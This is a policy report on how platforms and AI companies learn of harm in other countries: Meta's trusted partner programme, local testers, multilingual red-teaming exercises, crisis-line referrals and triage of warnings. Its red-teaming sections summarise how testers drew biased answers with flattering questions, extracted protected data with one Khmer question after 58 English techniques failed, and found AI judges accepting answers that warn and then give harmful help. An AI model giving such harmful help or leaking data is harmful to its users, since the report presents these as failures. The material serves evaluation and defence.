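| Period | Mainly 2022 and early 2023 | Second quarters of 2022 and 2024 |
| Usual wait | From the same day to several months | Median of 1.02 days in 2022 and 0.87 in 2024 |
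| Long waits | Almost all interviewees had waited more than a month for a reply | 31% of cases took more than five days in 2022, and 19% in 2024 |
| No reply | Almost all interviewees had experienced this | No figure |
| Volume | Varied from daily reports to one or two a year | 11,800 items in 2022 and 49,200 in 2024 |

Internews waited 232 days for Meta to reply about posts that Internews believed incited violence against LGBT people. Meta found that the posts broke no rule. After Russia's full-scale invasion, partners in Ukraine usually received an answer within 24 to 72 hours, while partners in Ethiopia waited weeks or months for answers to similar reports during the war in Tigray. Internews argues that Meta could respond as quickly elsewhere as it did in Ukraine if it assigned enough staff.

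Meta objected that such a small sample did not give "a full or accurate picture of the program", and called the problems outliers. It said partners who did not follow its reporting procedures or know its rules slowed its decisions. It blamed the pandemic for poor service between 2019 and 2021, and said it generally expected to deal with reports in one to five days.

The sample is a weakness. Internews could approach only organisations it knew belonged to the programme, and those with grievances may have been keener to take part. Meta keeps the list of partners secret for good security reasons, but it also refused to tell the partners about the review. Telling them could have helped Internews reach a larger and more varied group without revealing any names.

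Meta also complained that the review presented the programme as its only emergency service. Meta has a separate channel for human rights defenders and works with a helpline run by the digital rights group Access Now. However, every interviewee who had used the partner channel had reported something they believed would cause imminent harm. Meta's promise to prioritise such reports would have encouraged them to use the channel this way.

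### How both can be true

The different periods explain only part of the gap. On 21 June 2022, Internews filed the report that waited 232 days. Meta gives a median of 1.02 days for that same quarter. One slow case has almost no effect on a median, which would be the same whether the slowest tenth of cases took a week or a year.

The two sources also count different things. Meta counts cases, while Internews asked organisations whether they had ever experienced a long wait. Partners sent about 1,000 reports a month in early 2023, or an average of 26 a year each. Suppose that 5% of replies took more than a month and that every report ran the same risk. The chance that an average partner had at least one such wait within two years would be:

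1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

Even if 95% of reports got a reply within a month, almost every partner that filed 52 reports could have waited longer than that at least once. Over a third of Internews' interviewees had waited several months, which would be unsurprising if only 1% of replies took that long (1 − 0.99⁵² ≈ 41%). These estimates assume that long waits occur at random. They probably cluster in certain countries, in which case the overall shares would have to be higher for so many partners to have experienced one.

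A few frequent reporters can also dominate Meta's figures. Internews concluded that relatively few partners sent a large share of the reports. The next table uses invented numbers to show how this could affect the figures.

| Partners | Reports from each | All their reports | Resolved within five days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 frequent reporters | 160 | 800 | 760 (95%) |
| 100 occasional reporters | 2 | 200 | 50 (25%) |
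| All 105 | – | 1,000 | 810 (81%) |

Meta would correctly report that it had resolved 81% of cases within five days, even though the rate for 100 of the 105 partners would be 25%. This gap matters for detecting distant harm because an organisation that reports twice a year may be the only partner in its country.

One interviewee whose organisation frequently filed reports said that most received a reply within five days, but about 20% took weeks or got none. By Meta's own figures, the share of cases that took longer than five days fell from 31% to 19% over the two years, so the interviewee and Meta were probably describing much the same service.

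Meta measures the median time from the arrival of a case to the final response. A case that never gets a response has no duration to include, and Meta does not say whether it leaves such cases out. Other reports never became cases because Meta's system discarded emails from unapproved addresses without telling the sender.

Finally, the number of late replies can rise even when their share falls. Reported items grew 4.2-fold between the two quarters. If cases grew equally fast, the number that took more than five days grew about 2.6-fold (4.2 × 19 ÷ 31), even though Meta had become quicker on average. Cases may have grown more slowly, since one case can contain many links. The 1,000 monthly reports in early 2023 would be 3,000 a quarter, far fewer than the 11,800 items that partners reported in the second quarter of 2022.

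### The figures that would settle the dispute

The Oversight Board asked Meta for most of the necessary data. Meta's *Haitian Police Station Video* (2024) reproduces the request, which covered the distribution of resolution times by country, Meta's internal targets and its remedies when it misses them. Meta agreed to the full request. Its public summary gives global figures and regional trends, but no country breakdown or targets. The Board wanted Meta to give it the details directly and publish only a summary, so the Board may have received more than Meta published.

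Meta's regions are too large to test the comparison between Ukraine and Ethiopia. Ukraine belongs to the same region as Germany, and Ethiopia's results merge with those of every other African country. A useful table would give, for each country or small group of countries:

- the number of cases, and how many never received a final reply
- the time within which Meta resolved 50%, 90% and 99% of them
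- how often Meta acted, and how often it later reversed its decision
- the same figures with every partner counted equally, however many reports it sent

Meta probably already has most of this data. It told the Board that its internal dashboards track the number of cases, the closure rate and the average review time, and can break them down by region, type of abuse and real-world event.

When Internews asked for average response times, Meta replied that data protection laws prevented it from sharing information about action against other users. Internews correctly answered that averages contain no information about individual users. A better reason for caution is that a hostile government could learn from even a count of reports that somebody is reporting in a country with a single partner. Meta could avoid this by publishing combined figures for countries in similar situations, such as those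 at war, and giving each partner its own figures privately.

The latest figures are inconclusive. Meta removed more than 100,000 items as a result of the programme in 2024 and more than 60,000 in 2025. It does not say how many items partners reported in 2025, so they may have reported less or Meta may have rejected more. Meta also relaxed its rules on hateful conduct in January 2025, and 2024 was an exceptionally busy year for elections. Meta's report on 2025 gives no response times.

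SMEX, a digital rights organisation based in Lebanon, disputed Meta's claim of faster replies in early 2026, saying that its own helpdesk and others in the region had a different experience. SMEX gives no figures either, but its comment suggests that the problems Internews described did not end in 2023.

### Unpaid work and personal contacts

Meta doesn't pay partners for their reports. A partner's employee has to find the posts, explain what they mean and often answer questions about them weeks later. One interviewee described having to reopen every link a month after reporting it and read all the hatred again. Many partners also pass on requests from journalists and activists who have no other way to reach Meta.

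Internews estimates that the work uses millions of dollars of public aid, because the partners that reported most often had monitoring projects funded by bodies such as the US and EU governments. The reports alone would probably cost less. If each report took four hours at $20 an hour, 12,000 reports a year would cost $960,000. The estimate is plausible if it includes the monitoring needed to find the posts. These projects depend on donors, and some have since lost their funding.

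Meta says that since 2021 it has donated to about half of its partners in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East to support their general work. None of the partners Internews interviewed had received a donation. Some wanted payment, while others feared it would make them less willing to criticise Meta. A company could reduce this conflict of interest by paying partners a fixed amount through an independent fund, so that their income would not depend on which reports the company accepted.

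The design of the reporting channel added to partners' work. Meta allowed each organisation at most six approved email addresses, however many countries the organisation covered. At one organisation, the only person with access had left, and a colleague discovered the problem just before an election. Meta's reporting tool requires partners to use their personal accounts, which many refused to do. Meta cites the tool as an example of close consultation, but one partner, which had asked for a safer way to report, said Meta consulted it only after building a prototype. Five years later, that organisation hardly used the tool.

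Outside Ukraine, the partners who got the best service often avoided the official channel. They messaged Meta employees they knew on WhatsApp or Signal, and sometimes received an answer the same day. In some cases an employee got Meta to reverse a decision it had already sent to the partner. Facebook had also relied on personal contacts in Myanmar in 2017, before it had such a large formal programme.

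One partner's reports began to succeed when Meta appointed a new policy employee for the country. The partner's knowledge had not changed, but the new employee understood the issues and pursued the reports inside the company. When another partner heard about layoffs at Meta, they thought of writing to Zuckerberg, "please do not fire this man!" A company that relies on such contacts can lose its access to a country when one employee leaves.

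Slow replies can also discourage future reports, which can delay the detection of later harms. Two interviewees had stopped using the channel because Meta answered late or not at all, and others said they had become less likely to report.

Partners don't pass on everything they hear about. The digital rights group DRF says in *Board to Review for First Time Meta Approach to Disabling Accounts* (2026) that people who escalate reports, including trusted partners, often give low priority to harmful posts that resurface months or years later. A journalist who faces renewed threats because of an old post may therefore find that neither the platform nor the local partner treats the case as urgent.

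### Governments that report, or watch those who do

Partners often report posts by governments or armed groups, which may punish partners they identify. Some interviewees worried that Meta's policy staff, whose job includes dealing with governments, could see who had sent a report. Meta can reduce this danger by hiding partners' names from anyone who doesn't need them, including the employees who work most closely with the government concerned.

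A government could also try to become a flagger by setting up an apparently independent organisation or taking over a real one. Meta's checks might catch a crude attempt. But where the government controls the press and the register of organisations, a front group may have all the right documents, while a genuine critic may have a criminal case against them and years of hostile coverage. Meta already makes some allowance for this, since it can accept organisations registered as businesses in countries that severely restrict non-profits.

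The EU's rules offer less protection against this risk, because flaggers must be independent of platforms but not of governments. Public bodies can qualify, including police units that look for terrorist content. This may be reasonable where courts can restrain the police. If a company copied these rules in a country without independent courts, it would give priority to reports from authorities that some users need protection from.

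Governments can often report posts openly. SMEX criticised Meta for giving authorities new channels to ask it to remove election content under Meta's own rules. Meta removes a post worldwide when an official points out that it breaks those rules, but when it acts on a request under national law, it usually blocks the post only in that country and counts the case in a public report.

The Oversight Board asked Meta to publish the number and outcomes of government requests made under Meta's own rules. In its progress report for the second half of 2025, Meta described the recommendation as partly implemented and closed the matter. It pointed to its reports on the EU and Turkey, and to case studies of requests elsewhere. For most other countries, outsiders still cannot tell how often officials make such requests.

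In December 2025 the UN Special Rapporteur on Human Rights Defenders asked Meta, in a letter titled *Meta*, how it responds to government pressure, how it prevents coordinated false reports against activists, and how it works with trusted partners, particularly in underrepresented regions and languages. According to the published version of the letter, Meta had not replied.

A company can give a trusted flagger's reports priority and still reject them, but only if someone other than the flagger understands the posts. In a country where it has no staff, the company could ask a second organisation, preferably one based abroad with different funders, to assess a sample of each flagger's reports without knowing who sent them. It could also check whether a flagger mostly reports critics of the government. A clear pattern in either check would not prove bad faith, but it would justify a closer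 look before the company removes anything else.

### What a flagger can see of a private AI conversation

Meta's partners usually send links to posts, accounts or groups, which Meta's reviewers can open. A private chatbot conversation usually has no such link, so a flagger learns of it only if the user shows it to someone or its effects become visible elsewhere.

Suppose three refugees tell a legal aid group that they contacted their own country's embassy because a chatbot recommended it. The group recognises the danger and knows that several people received the same advice, while the company has the conversations in its logs. Together they have the evidence they need, provided the refugees agree to share the conversations and the company can find them.

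The legal aid group probably sees only a small share of the people affected. If it meets 2% of those who received the advice, three cases would suggest about 150 in total. That estimate is very rough, and people who contact a legal aid group may differ from those who don't, but it shows why a company shouldn't treat the three reports as isolated mistakes.

A chatbot's answers vary, so the company's first attempt may not reproduce the advice a flagger reported. If a question produces that advice one time in ten, a reviewer would need to ask it 29 times for a 95% chance of seeing the advice at least once (1 − 0.9²⁹ ≈ 95%). The reviewer should use the question's original language and wording.

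The remedy also differs, because Meta can remove a post, while an AI company has to change how its model responds to a whole class of questions. The closest part of Meta's programme is the sixth step, in which reports lead to changes in the rules. In the second quarter of 2024, Meta's reviewers referred just over 600 reported items to its policy team, up from about 40 two years earlier but still only about 1.2% of all the items partners reported that quarter. Nearly every serious report about a chatbot would need this kind of attention, so an AI company might need more specialists per report than Meta does.

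Article 22 of the EU's Digital Services Act would rarely help, because it applies to online platforms that distribute users' content to the public, and a chatbot that answers one person in private does not do that. If the user posts the answer on a social network, a trusted flagger can report the post there, but that platform cannot correct the chatbot.

### Whether AI companies have comparable networks

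Meta is an AI company that already has a network of local organisations, called Trusted Partners. In 2024 it consulted more than 40 of them in 20 countries on policies and products, including AI chatbots. Meta says partners were also effective at spotting misuse of AI-generated content. But under Meta's definition, partners can report content and accounts on Facebook and Instagram. Its published figures do not show whether any partner has used the reporting channel for an answer from Meta's chatbot.

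No other major chatbot developer is publicly known to run a standing network of this size for reporting harmful answers in its users' countries. ElevenLabs' cooperation with India's Deepfakes Analysis Unit had some of the same features, but it dealt with recordings that people could forward. To learn of dangerous advice, an AI company would need to work with organisations that meet the people who follow it, such as clinics, refugee groups and crisis lines.

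In March 2026 OpenAI launched its Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders who report safety problems in its products, as software companies have long done for security flaws. Its advantages over Meta's programme are that it pays and that a researcher can report a problem without first getting an organisation admitted to a network.

Bounties are better suited to faults in a product than to harm in a particular place. They reward people who know how to test software and can demonstrate a problem, ideally in a way the company can repeat. A nurse in Kano who notices that several parents have followed the same wrong advice from a chatbot has strong evidence of a problem, but she may have only their descriptions of what it said, which may not be enough for a bug report. She also needs to know quickly what to tell the next parent, and a reward several weeks later would not help with that.

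A technically skilled researcher could turn the nurse's observation into a series of tests and report the fault to the company through the bounty, but somebody would first have to connect the researcher with the nurse. In a flagging network, the company is responsible for making that connection, and it could pay the nurse's organisation for its time whether or not the tests reproduce the answer.

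## Local organisations as monitors, testers and advisers

Trusted flaggers mostly report harm that they or the people they help have already experienced. A company can also have local people look for harm before anyone reports it. For example, a Farsi speaker who tested the chatbot before launch could have found the embassy answer before any refugee read it.

| Arrangement | What local people do | What the company gains | What it is likely to miss |
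|---|---|---|---|
| Testing by native speakers | Question the chatbot and judge its answers, before launch and after each update | Examples of harmful answers before many users see them | Questions the testers did not think of |
| Standing review | Read a sample of real conversations every day or week | Failures that users did not notice | Rare harms, and whatever happened after the chat |
| Word lists and warning signs | Record slurs, dialect words and dangerous dates, and keep the record current | Things to search for in the logs | Terms that came into use after the last update |
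| Service partners | Help people in crisis, patients or refugees | Knowledge of what happened to users afterwards | People who never seek help |

### Singapore's regional tests

Red teaming means trying to make a system fail to find its weaknesses. In November 2024, IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, brought together 54 experts from nine Asian countries to look for cultural stereotypes in four AI models. The experts, who met in Singapore, specialised in subjects such as linguistics and sociology. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), they first listed the kinds of bias that mattered most in their own countries. India's group included caste, and South Korea's included physical appearance. The experts then wrote to the models as ordinary users would, in English and in a language of their region, and flagged answers they considered biased.

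Trained annotators accepted 1,335 of the 2,209 flagged answers, or 60%. In an online round the next month, 308 people flagged 3,104 answers and annotators accepted 61%. Annotators therefore disagreed with the testers on about two in five flagged answers, so a company should not rely on a single tester's view.

Of the answers accepted in the first round, 86.1% needed only one prompt. Questions that sounded complimentary worked particularly well, such as which Chinese city is the richest or which South Korean province has the prettiest people. Software that detects hostile questions would probably miss these.

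Regional languages accounted for 69.4% of the accepted answers. IMDA cautions that this partly reflects how well the testers knew each language. The figure also counts only successful attempts, so it does not measure the failure rate. A tester who got 30 biased answers from 40 questions would count the same as one who got 30 from 400.

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes a second exercise, in which more than 80 people from 14 countries, including Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar, tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. One tester needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but in Khmer the same app revealed the data after one simple question.

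### The joint test in ten languages

Government AI safety institutes and similar offices from eight countries and the EU tested two models together in early 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, describe the procedure:

1. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine other languages, and native speakers checked the translations. The prompts concerned privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules.
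2. Singapore's institute put the prompts to two freely downloadable models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2.
3. A third AI model judged whether each answer was acceptable.
4. Native speakers reviewed the answers and recorded why they disagreed with the AI judge.

Native speakers accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Both models generally did slightly worse in languages other than English. In Kiswahili, the gap between them reached 31 percentage points in some categories, so a company that replaces the model behind its chatbot needs to test each language again.

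The AI judge's verdicts differed from the native speakers' in every language, but by very different amounts.

| Language | Share of verdicts that differed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| English, Cantonese, Kiswahili, Malay | 5% or less each |

Japanese has plenty of digital text, so a company cannot assume that a judge works well in every large language. The judge and human reviewers disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help anyway. Accepting such answers makes a chatbot look safer than it is. In one case, a user asked about DNA-testing a lock of hair that belonged to a named man. The model mentioned legal considerations, then explained what the test would need. The judge accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer rejected it.

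Some of the disagreement was probably human error. Most languages had few reviewers, and some reviewers changed their minds when they read the same prompt again.

A later joint exercise tested AI agents, which carry out tasks for a user, in English and eight other languages. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) explains that the institutes used two AI judges this time to better assess how reliable such judges are. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) reports that the judging was least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. In the earlier test, Kiswahili had been among the four languages with the least disagreement. A company that checks its AI judge in a language on one kind of task therefore cannot rely on the result for another kind.

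Adan and colleagues also examined who controlled the tests. Kenya's institute wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record that it ran any models itself. Testers who only receive finished answers cannot ask a follow-up question when an answer looks suspicious. None of the five African benchmarking projects in the same study documents access to a model before its release, which only the developer can give, so their results came too late to affect the decision to launch.

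### How eight deployers learned of failures

Non-profit services provide some of the best evidence on standing review. *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026) studied eight AI deployments in seven countries and 18 languages, drawing on interviews with ten developers and seven experts in fields such as health and farming. The systems served groups such as farmers, patients, teachers and courts, and the largest had about 350,000 users.

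All eight teams regularly analysed their logs and collected feedback in several ways. Experts at two Indian health services, ASHABot and CataractBot, received each day's conversations by email and could ask the developers for corrections. The volunteers who taught farmers to use VetBot, a veterinary chatbot, also told the developers what the farmers thought of it.

| Service | Failure | Who noticed |
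|---|---|---|
| VetBot | Gave treatments for goats when asked about lambs, because the Tamil words are similar | Subject experts |
| VetBot | Did not recognise dialect words for "fever" | Staff |
| ASHABot, for community health workers | Could not answer questions about a new state benefit for families with a baby girl | Experts who read logs and feedback |

A safety classifier would have found none of these failures, because nothing in the conversations looked dangerous. But finding a failure did not always lead to a good remedy. VetBot's developers added dialect words to the chatbot's instructions until there were too many, and then asked farmers to use standard Tamil. Farmers who could not might have stopped using the service, and their problems would no longer have appeared in the logs.

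PROMPTS, a text-message service for mothers in Kenya, Ghana and Nigeria, sent urgent and medical questions to its own help desk. When it added Hausa, a help-desk expert checked the AI's replies until the developers trusted them. Replies in Swahili, which the model handled better, could go out without this check. Another company could use the rule of three to decide when to stop checking. If an expert found no dangerous replies among 3,000, then probably fewer than 1 in 1,000 replies would be dangerous, provided the expert recognised dangerous replies reliably.

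Reviewing every message is feasible only for small services. Doctors reviewed every message CataractBot sent to about 2,000 patients. PROMPTS handled about 1.1 million texts a month, and reviewing each for 30 seconds would have required about 57 full-time reviewers.

Reviewers also need time set aside for the work. When ASHABot could not answer a question, it forwarded the question to local experts on WhatsApp, but they had other jobs and often replied too late. Some health workers had to leave a patient without guidance. PROMPTS avoided this problem because its help desk had dedicated staff.

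None of the eight teams looked for subtler harms such as caste bias, because they lacked time and money. Several worked in India, for which the experts at Singapore's exercise had made caste a priority. People with local knowledge can miss a harm they know well if nobody is assigned to look for it. The interviews also cannot reveal failures that all the teams overlooked.

### Word lists and warning signs

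The team behind FarmerChat, another of the eight services, listed Bhojpuri words that farmers in the Indian state of Bihar commonly use in place of Hindi ones. The software replaces them with the Hindi words before it interprets a question. A list of slurs could help a monitoring system in a similar way, although the teams that Dennison and colleagues studied made their lists for subjects such as farming and health.

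Such a list needs to explain how each word is used. An entry for *aboki* would give its meaning in each part of Nigeria and explain that the word can become a threat when a message gives people a deadline to leave. It would also say when someone last checked the entry. Without these details, a search would mostly return harmless messages.

Local people can also list phrases that signal an emergency. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation gave an example at a conference session, reported in Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026). The local phrase for "waters have broken" can translate literally as "thrown away water", so an AI system might not detect that a woman is in labour.

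The list should also include dates, so that the company knows when to search its logs more closely. A local adviser could add elections, court verdicts, religious festivals and anniversaries of massacres, and explain which groups might be in danger.

Nobody can keep a complete list of local terms for a whole country. An expert at FarmerChat said that some words are understood only in a very small area, and that a large service could hardly cover them all. The Indian lesson-planning service Shiksha Copilot settled for dividing the state of Karnataka into three regions. A company could do the same and ask one person in each region for updates every month, and more often before an election.

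### Crisis lines and ThroughLine

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have hired ThroughLine, a New Zealand start-up that directs chatbot users in distress to local crisis lines. Its network has 1,600 helplines in 180 countries, according to Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* (2026). Elliot Taylor, a former youth worker, runs the company from home.

Anthropic says a classifier in its app scans conversations for signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. When it finds them, a banner offers the user a helpline to call, a trained person to chat with, or other resources in their country. ThroughLine supplies the contacts. It collects details from the helplines and checks that selected phone numbers work.

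This could prevent much of the harm from wrong crisis numbers, but only if someone or something recognises the distress and offers the contact. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) reports research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but often failed to refer users to help. A banner also does not correct a wrong number in the chatbot's own answer.

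Some countries have no helpline. ThroughLine attributes this to small populations, weak mental health services and cultural or legal obstacles. Only a quarter of countries with fewer than a million people have a helpline, and up to 52 countries have legal restrictions on suicide.

The arrangement has a large gap as a way to detect harm, because it sends users to crisis lines without bringing information back. OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT* tells users that helpline staff cannot file reports with OpenAI or pass on feedback about its products. If five callers in a month told a counsellor that ChatGPT had made things worse, she would have no special channel for telling the company.

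One good reason to keep the conversations separate is that callers might say less if they thought an AI company could hear them. But a helpline could send only a monthly count of callers who had mentioned a chatbot, broken down by language and type of advice. ThroughLine already contacts helplines regularly to update their details, so it could collect these counts for all three companies. Anthropic has internal procedures for safety concerns raised by users or third parties, which would cover a helpline's warning, but it would learn more if it asked helplines for such warnings.

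ThroughLine has so far focused on problems such as self-harm, domestic violence and eating disorders, and Taylor is considering adding violent extremism. The case of the refugee and the embassy advice would fit none of these categories. A company would need a similar arrangement with legal aid groups to hear about it.

### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Five research organisations, including Digital Futures Lab in India and ITS Rio in Brazil, launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI on 20 February 2026. Urvashi Aneja, who founded Digital Futures Lab, argued at the launch that local organisations can find risks that laboratory tests do not reveal. According to Digital Watch, she announced five projects for the following year:

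- tests of how well AI works in different languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to support a database of incidents
- work on how governments buy AI systems
- better methods of evaluation, applied to AI's effects on jobs
- evaluations of AI tools that give health information

No results from these projects were publicly known by early December 2026. The second and fifth projects would be especially useful for detecting harm, since victims of sexual abuse often stay silent and patients often cannot recognise bad advice.

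One founding partner, the Global Center on AI Governance, has already organised local research on a large scale. For its *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026), researchers in every region gathered more than 68,000 pieces of data on 135 countries and territories. The project shows that a single organisation can find and coordinate researchers in most of the world's countries, but the index covers government policies and does not identify which AI systems are causing harm.

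### Choosing whose judgement to trust

One organisation cannot speak for everybody who shares a language. Cantonese has more than 85 million native speakers, about 90% of them in southern and south-eastern China. For the joint test, Canada's institute translated the prompts into the Cantonese of Hong Kong but judged the answers by the laws and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. Vij and colleagues report that some prompts about malicious uses became invalid as a result. The institute's judgements are a poor guide to what a user in Guangzhou would consider harmful.

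The problem is worse when communities are in conflict. During Ethiopia's war, an organisation that supported the government might have read a post naming a "traitor" as a patriotic warning, while a Tigrayan organisation would have seen a threat to the person's life. An outsider who knew neither organisation's politics would have found both interpretations convincing.

A company can look for such differences by giving two organisations from different communities the same conversations, without showing either the other's answers. Suppose each reads 200 conversations. The first flags 30, the second flags 32, and only 10 are on both lists. The two organisations disagree about 42 conversations, even though their totals are almost the same. If most of the 20 that only the first flagged concern insults to its own community, the company has learned that the second tends to overlook those insults.

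Investigating every serious harm that any one reviewer reports is safer than taking a vote, though it produces more false alarms. If three reviewers come from the majority population and one from a minority, the three can outvote the fourth on every harm that only the minority recognises.

### Payment, exhaustion and lost capacity

Unpaid partners can soon have more work than they can manage. At Shiksha Copilot, teachers had to review about 800 lesson plans for each of six grades in every state that used the service. At ten minutes a plan, that comes to 800 hours per state, and the work starts again whenever the curriculum changes. One of the project's experts told Dennison and colleagues that this workload threatened the project's future.

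Payment can make partners less willing to criticise a company, as some of Meta's partners feared. The makers of Uhura, an African test of AI models, used free credits from OpenAI to test models, including OpenAI's own. Nobody has shown that this affected the results, but a company can withdraw such support after an embarrassing finding. Adan and colleagues recommend giving testers renewable access for several years, control of their methods and freedom to publish.

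Many fact-checkers already depend on one source for much of their income. The International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026) surveyed 141 organisations in 71 countries. Of these, 56.9% received at least half of their 2025 revenue from a single source. Meta's fact-checking programme supplied an average of 34.3% of revenue, down from 45.5% the year before. Only 2.9% of the organisations had a formal agreement with an AI company.

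Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States in 2025 but continued it elsewhere. Early that year, nearly 160 fact-checking projects, about a third of those active worldwide, belonged to the programme, according to Reporters' Lab's *2025 census* (2025). If Meta closed the rest of the programme, AI companies could lose potential partners in many countries at once.

Local organisations have already lost much of their capacity. Internews has lost 95% of its US government funding since 2025. The fact-checkers' survey shows how the cuts have spread:

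| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that cut full-time staff | 14.9% | 38.3% |
| Organisations that added full-time staff | 42.6% | 23.4% |
| Organisations that checked claims about public health | 95.6% | 86.1% |

At the end of 2025, 76% of the organisations that answered a survey described their finances as vulnerable or in crisis. The true position may be worse, because organisations that had closed could not answer.

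The Mongolian Fact-Checking Center lost money when Meta, its main source of revenue, scaled back its support. *Global fact-checkers soldier on despite funding cuts* (Francisco, 2026) reports that the centre turned to government bodies and private companies, and worked with the police against scams. Its founder says it has protected its editorial independence. But in a country where people fear the police, a partnership like this could discourage victims from coming forward.

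These losses can mislead a company that counts its partners' reports. If an organisation dismisses two of its four monitors and its reports fall by half, the harm may not have fallen. The company should ask its partners every few months how many people are still monitoring, and divide the number of reports by the hours those people spent.

### Partnership compared with hiring

A company can also hire a few people who know the country's language and politics. They would have some advantages over a partner organisation and some disadvantages.

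| | Local partner | Small hired team |
|---|---|---|
| Access to private conversations | Usually only those that users share | Yes, within the company's privacy rules |
| Contact with people who were harmed | Often direct | Rare |
| Freedom to criticise the company in public | Yes, if the contract allows it | Very little |
| Influence inside the company | Depends on having a good contact | Can raise a case with colleagues directly |
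| Main risks | Loses funding, or favours one side | Loses touch with the country, or faces layoffs |

The best argument for hiring is that a company can't act on a warning until somebody inside it understands the warning. In Myanmar, local groups warned Facebook for years while it had hardly any employees who could read the posts. A hired team can also search the logs for similar cases on the day a warning arrives, which a partner normally cannot do. The team can live abroad if a government might threaten its members.

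A team of three for each language would allow for holidays and second opinions. If each person cost $40,000 a year, including overheads, covering 100 languages would cost $12 million a year. The largest AI developers could easily afford that, but a small firm that sells a health app built on another company's model would have to rely on partners or on the model's developer.

Deployers have the strongest reason to work with local organisations when harm happens outside the conversation with the AI. Employees who could read every log would still not know that a patient had stopped taking a medicine or that an official had detained a refugee. A clinic or legal aid group might find out the same week. People may also tell a local nurse things they would never tell a foreign company, and a local partner can go to the press if the company ignores its warnings.

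A developer with neither staff nor partner organisations in a country should usually hire staff first, because without them it will struggle to judge partners' warnings or notice when partners take sides. The new employees can then choose the partners and check their work. The developer should find partners first if it has very few users there, or if the most serious risks involve people who would avoid any contact with it.

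Companies could share the cost for smaller languages, as three competitors already do by using ThroughLine. If five companies each needed a Tigrinya speaker three days a week, they could jointly employ three people full-time. Each company would have to keep its users' conversations separate, but the reviewers could warn all five when the same dangerous advice appeared in more than one chatbot.

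## How companies rank warnings and decide to act

Even when someone at a company understands a warning from another country, the company has to weigh it against every other warning it receives. Facebook's executives had heard about the danger in Myanmar for years before they hired enough people to deal with it. AI companies also have to choose between warnings, because their software flags more conversations than their employees can read.

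### From a signal to a decision

When the legal aid group reports the embassy advice that three refugees received, the company has five things to do:

1. Confirm the warning. An employee searches the logs for the conversations, or asks the chatbot the refugees' question in their own language until the advice appears.
2. Judge the severity, which depends here on how the refugees' government treats people who have left.
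3. Find an owner, meaning one employee who is responsible for the case and has the authority to change something.
4. Choose a response, such as correcting the model, blocking an answer, banning a user or doing nothing.
5. Decide whom to tell. Other refugees who received the same advice need a warning, and the country where they now live may be able to protect them.

Under the UN Guiding Principles, the severity of a harm depends on how grave it is, how many people it affects and whether anyone can put it right. A company that cannot deal with everything at once should start with the most severe harms and those that would become irreversible if it waited.

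An employee without local knowledge can tell from a translation that the message from Lagos gives people until Friday to leave a market, but not who those people are or whether mobs have attacked them before. The company could treat such messages as severe until someone who knows the country has read them. Some harmless messages would then be reviewed sooner than they need to be, but if the company rated such messages lower at first, the Lagos one might wait until after Friday.

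OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles ChatGPT conversations that may involve violence. Software flags a conversation, and trained reviewers assess it alongside the user's earlier behaviour. They can dismiss the case, escalate it to investigators or ban the user. Investigators rate the risk using structured criteria, and if they find an imminent and credible risk to other people, OpenAI notifies the police. The document does not explain how reviewers handle a conversation in a language that none of them reads.

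This process is meant to find dangerous users, so it would not suit the refugees' case. They have broken no rule, and the fault lies in the chatbot's answer. The case would need an owner who can change the model, and a support employee who receives the legal aid group's email may not know who that is. Allan Brooks's complaints to OpenAI stalled at this step.

### The people who read the flags

The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. OpenAI apparently intends to keep the group small. It plans to encrypt chats so that its own staff cannot normally read them, and to have automated systems look for safety problems. Only the most serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might go to what OpenAI calls "a small, highly vetted team of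 human reviewers".

OpenAI's figure is that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, which is 150,000 people for every 100 million users. Reading about each of them for five minutes would take 12,500 hours a week, the work of more than 300 full-time reviewers. Software therefore has to select the cases that people see.

The workload is much smaller for a small language. If its speakers make up 0.1% of those users and are in danger at the same rate as the rest, there are 150 cases a week, which one part-time reviewer could read in 12.5 hours. In a small market, having one person who reads the language therefore matters far more than having a large team.

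### How Facebook ranked countries

In October 2021 two of Facebook's directors, Sissons and Isaac, explained in *Our Approach to Countries at Risk* how the company decided which countries needed most attention. Every six months it reviewed where the risk of violence and other offline harm was highest. It considered how central its apps had become to a society, current events such as elections, and long-term conditions such as social tensions. It assessed the long-term conditions using regional experts, its own data and more than 60 other sources, including academic databases of armed conflict.

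Newton's *The tier list* (2021), an article in The Verge, used internal documents to show how Facebook had sorted countries in late 2019, before the 2020 elections.

| Tier | Countries | What Facebook provided |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Brazil, India, United States | Continuous monitoring from "war rooms", and alerts to election officials |
| 1 | Germany, Indonesia, Iran, Israel, Italy | Similar help, with less of it outside the election period |
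| 2 | 22 others | No war rooms |
| 3 | All the rest | A review of election posts only if moderators escalated them |

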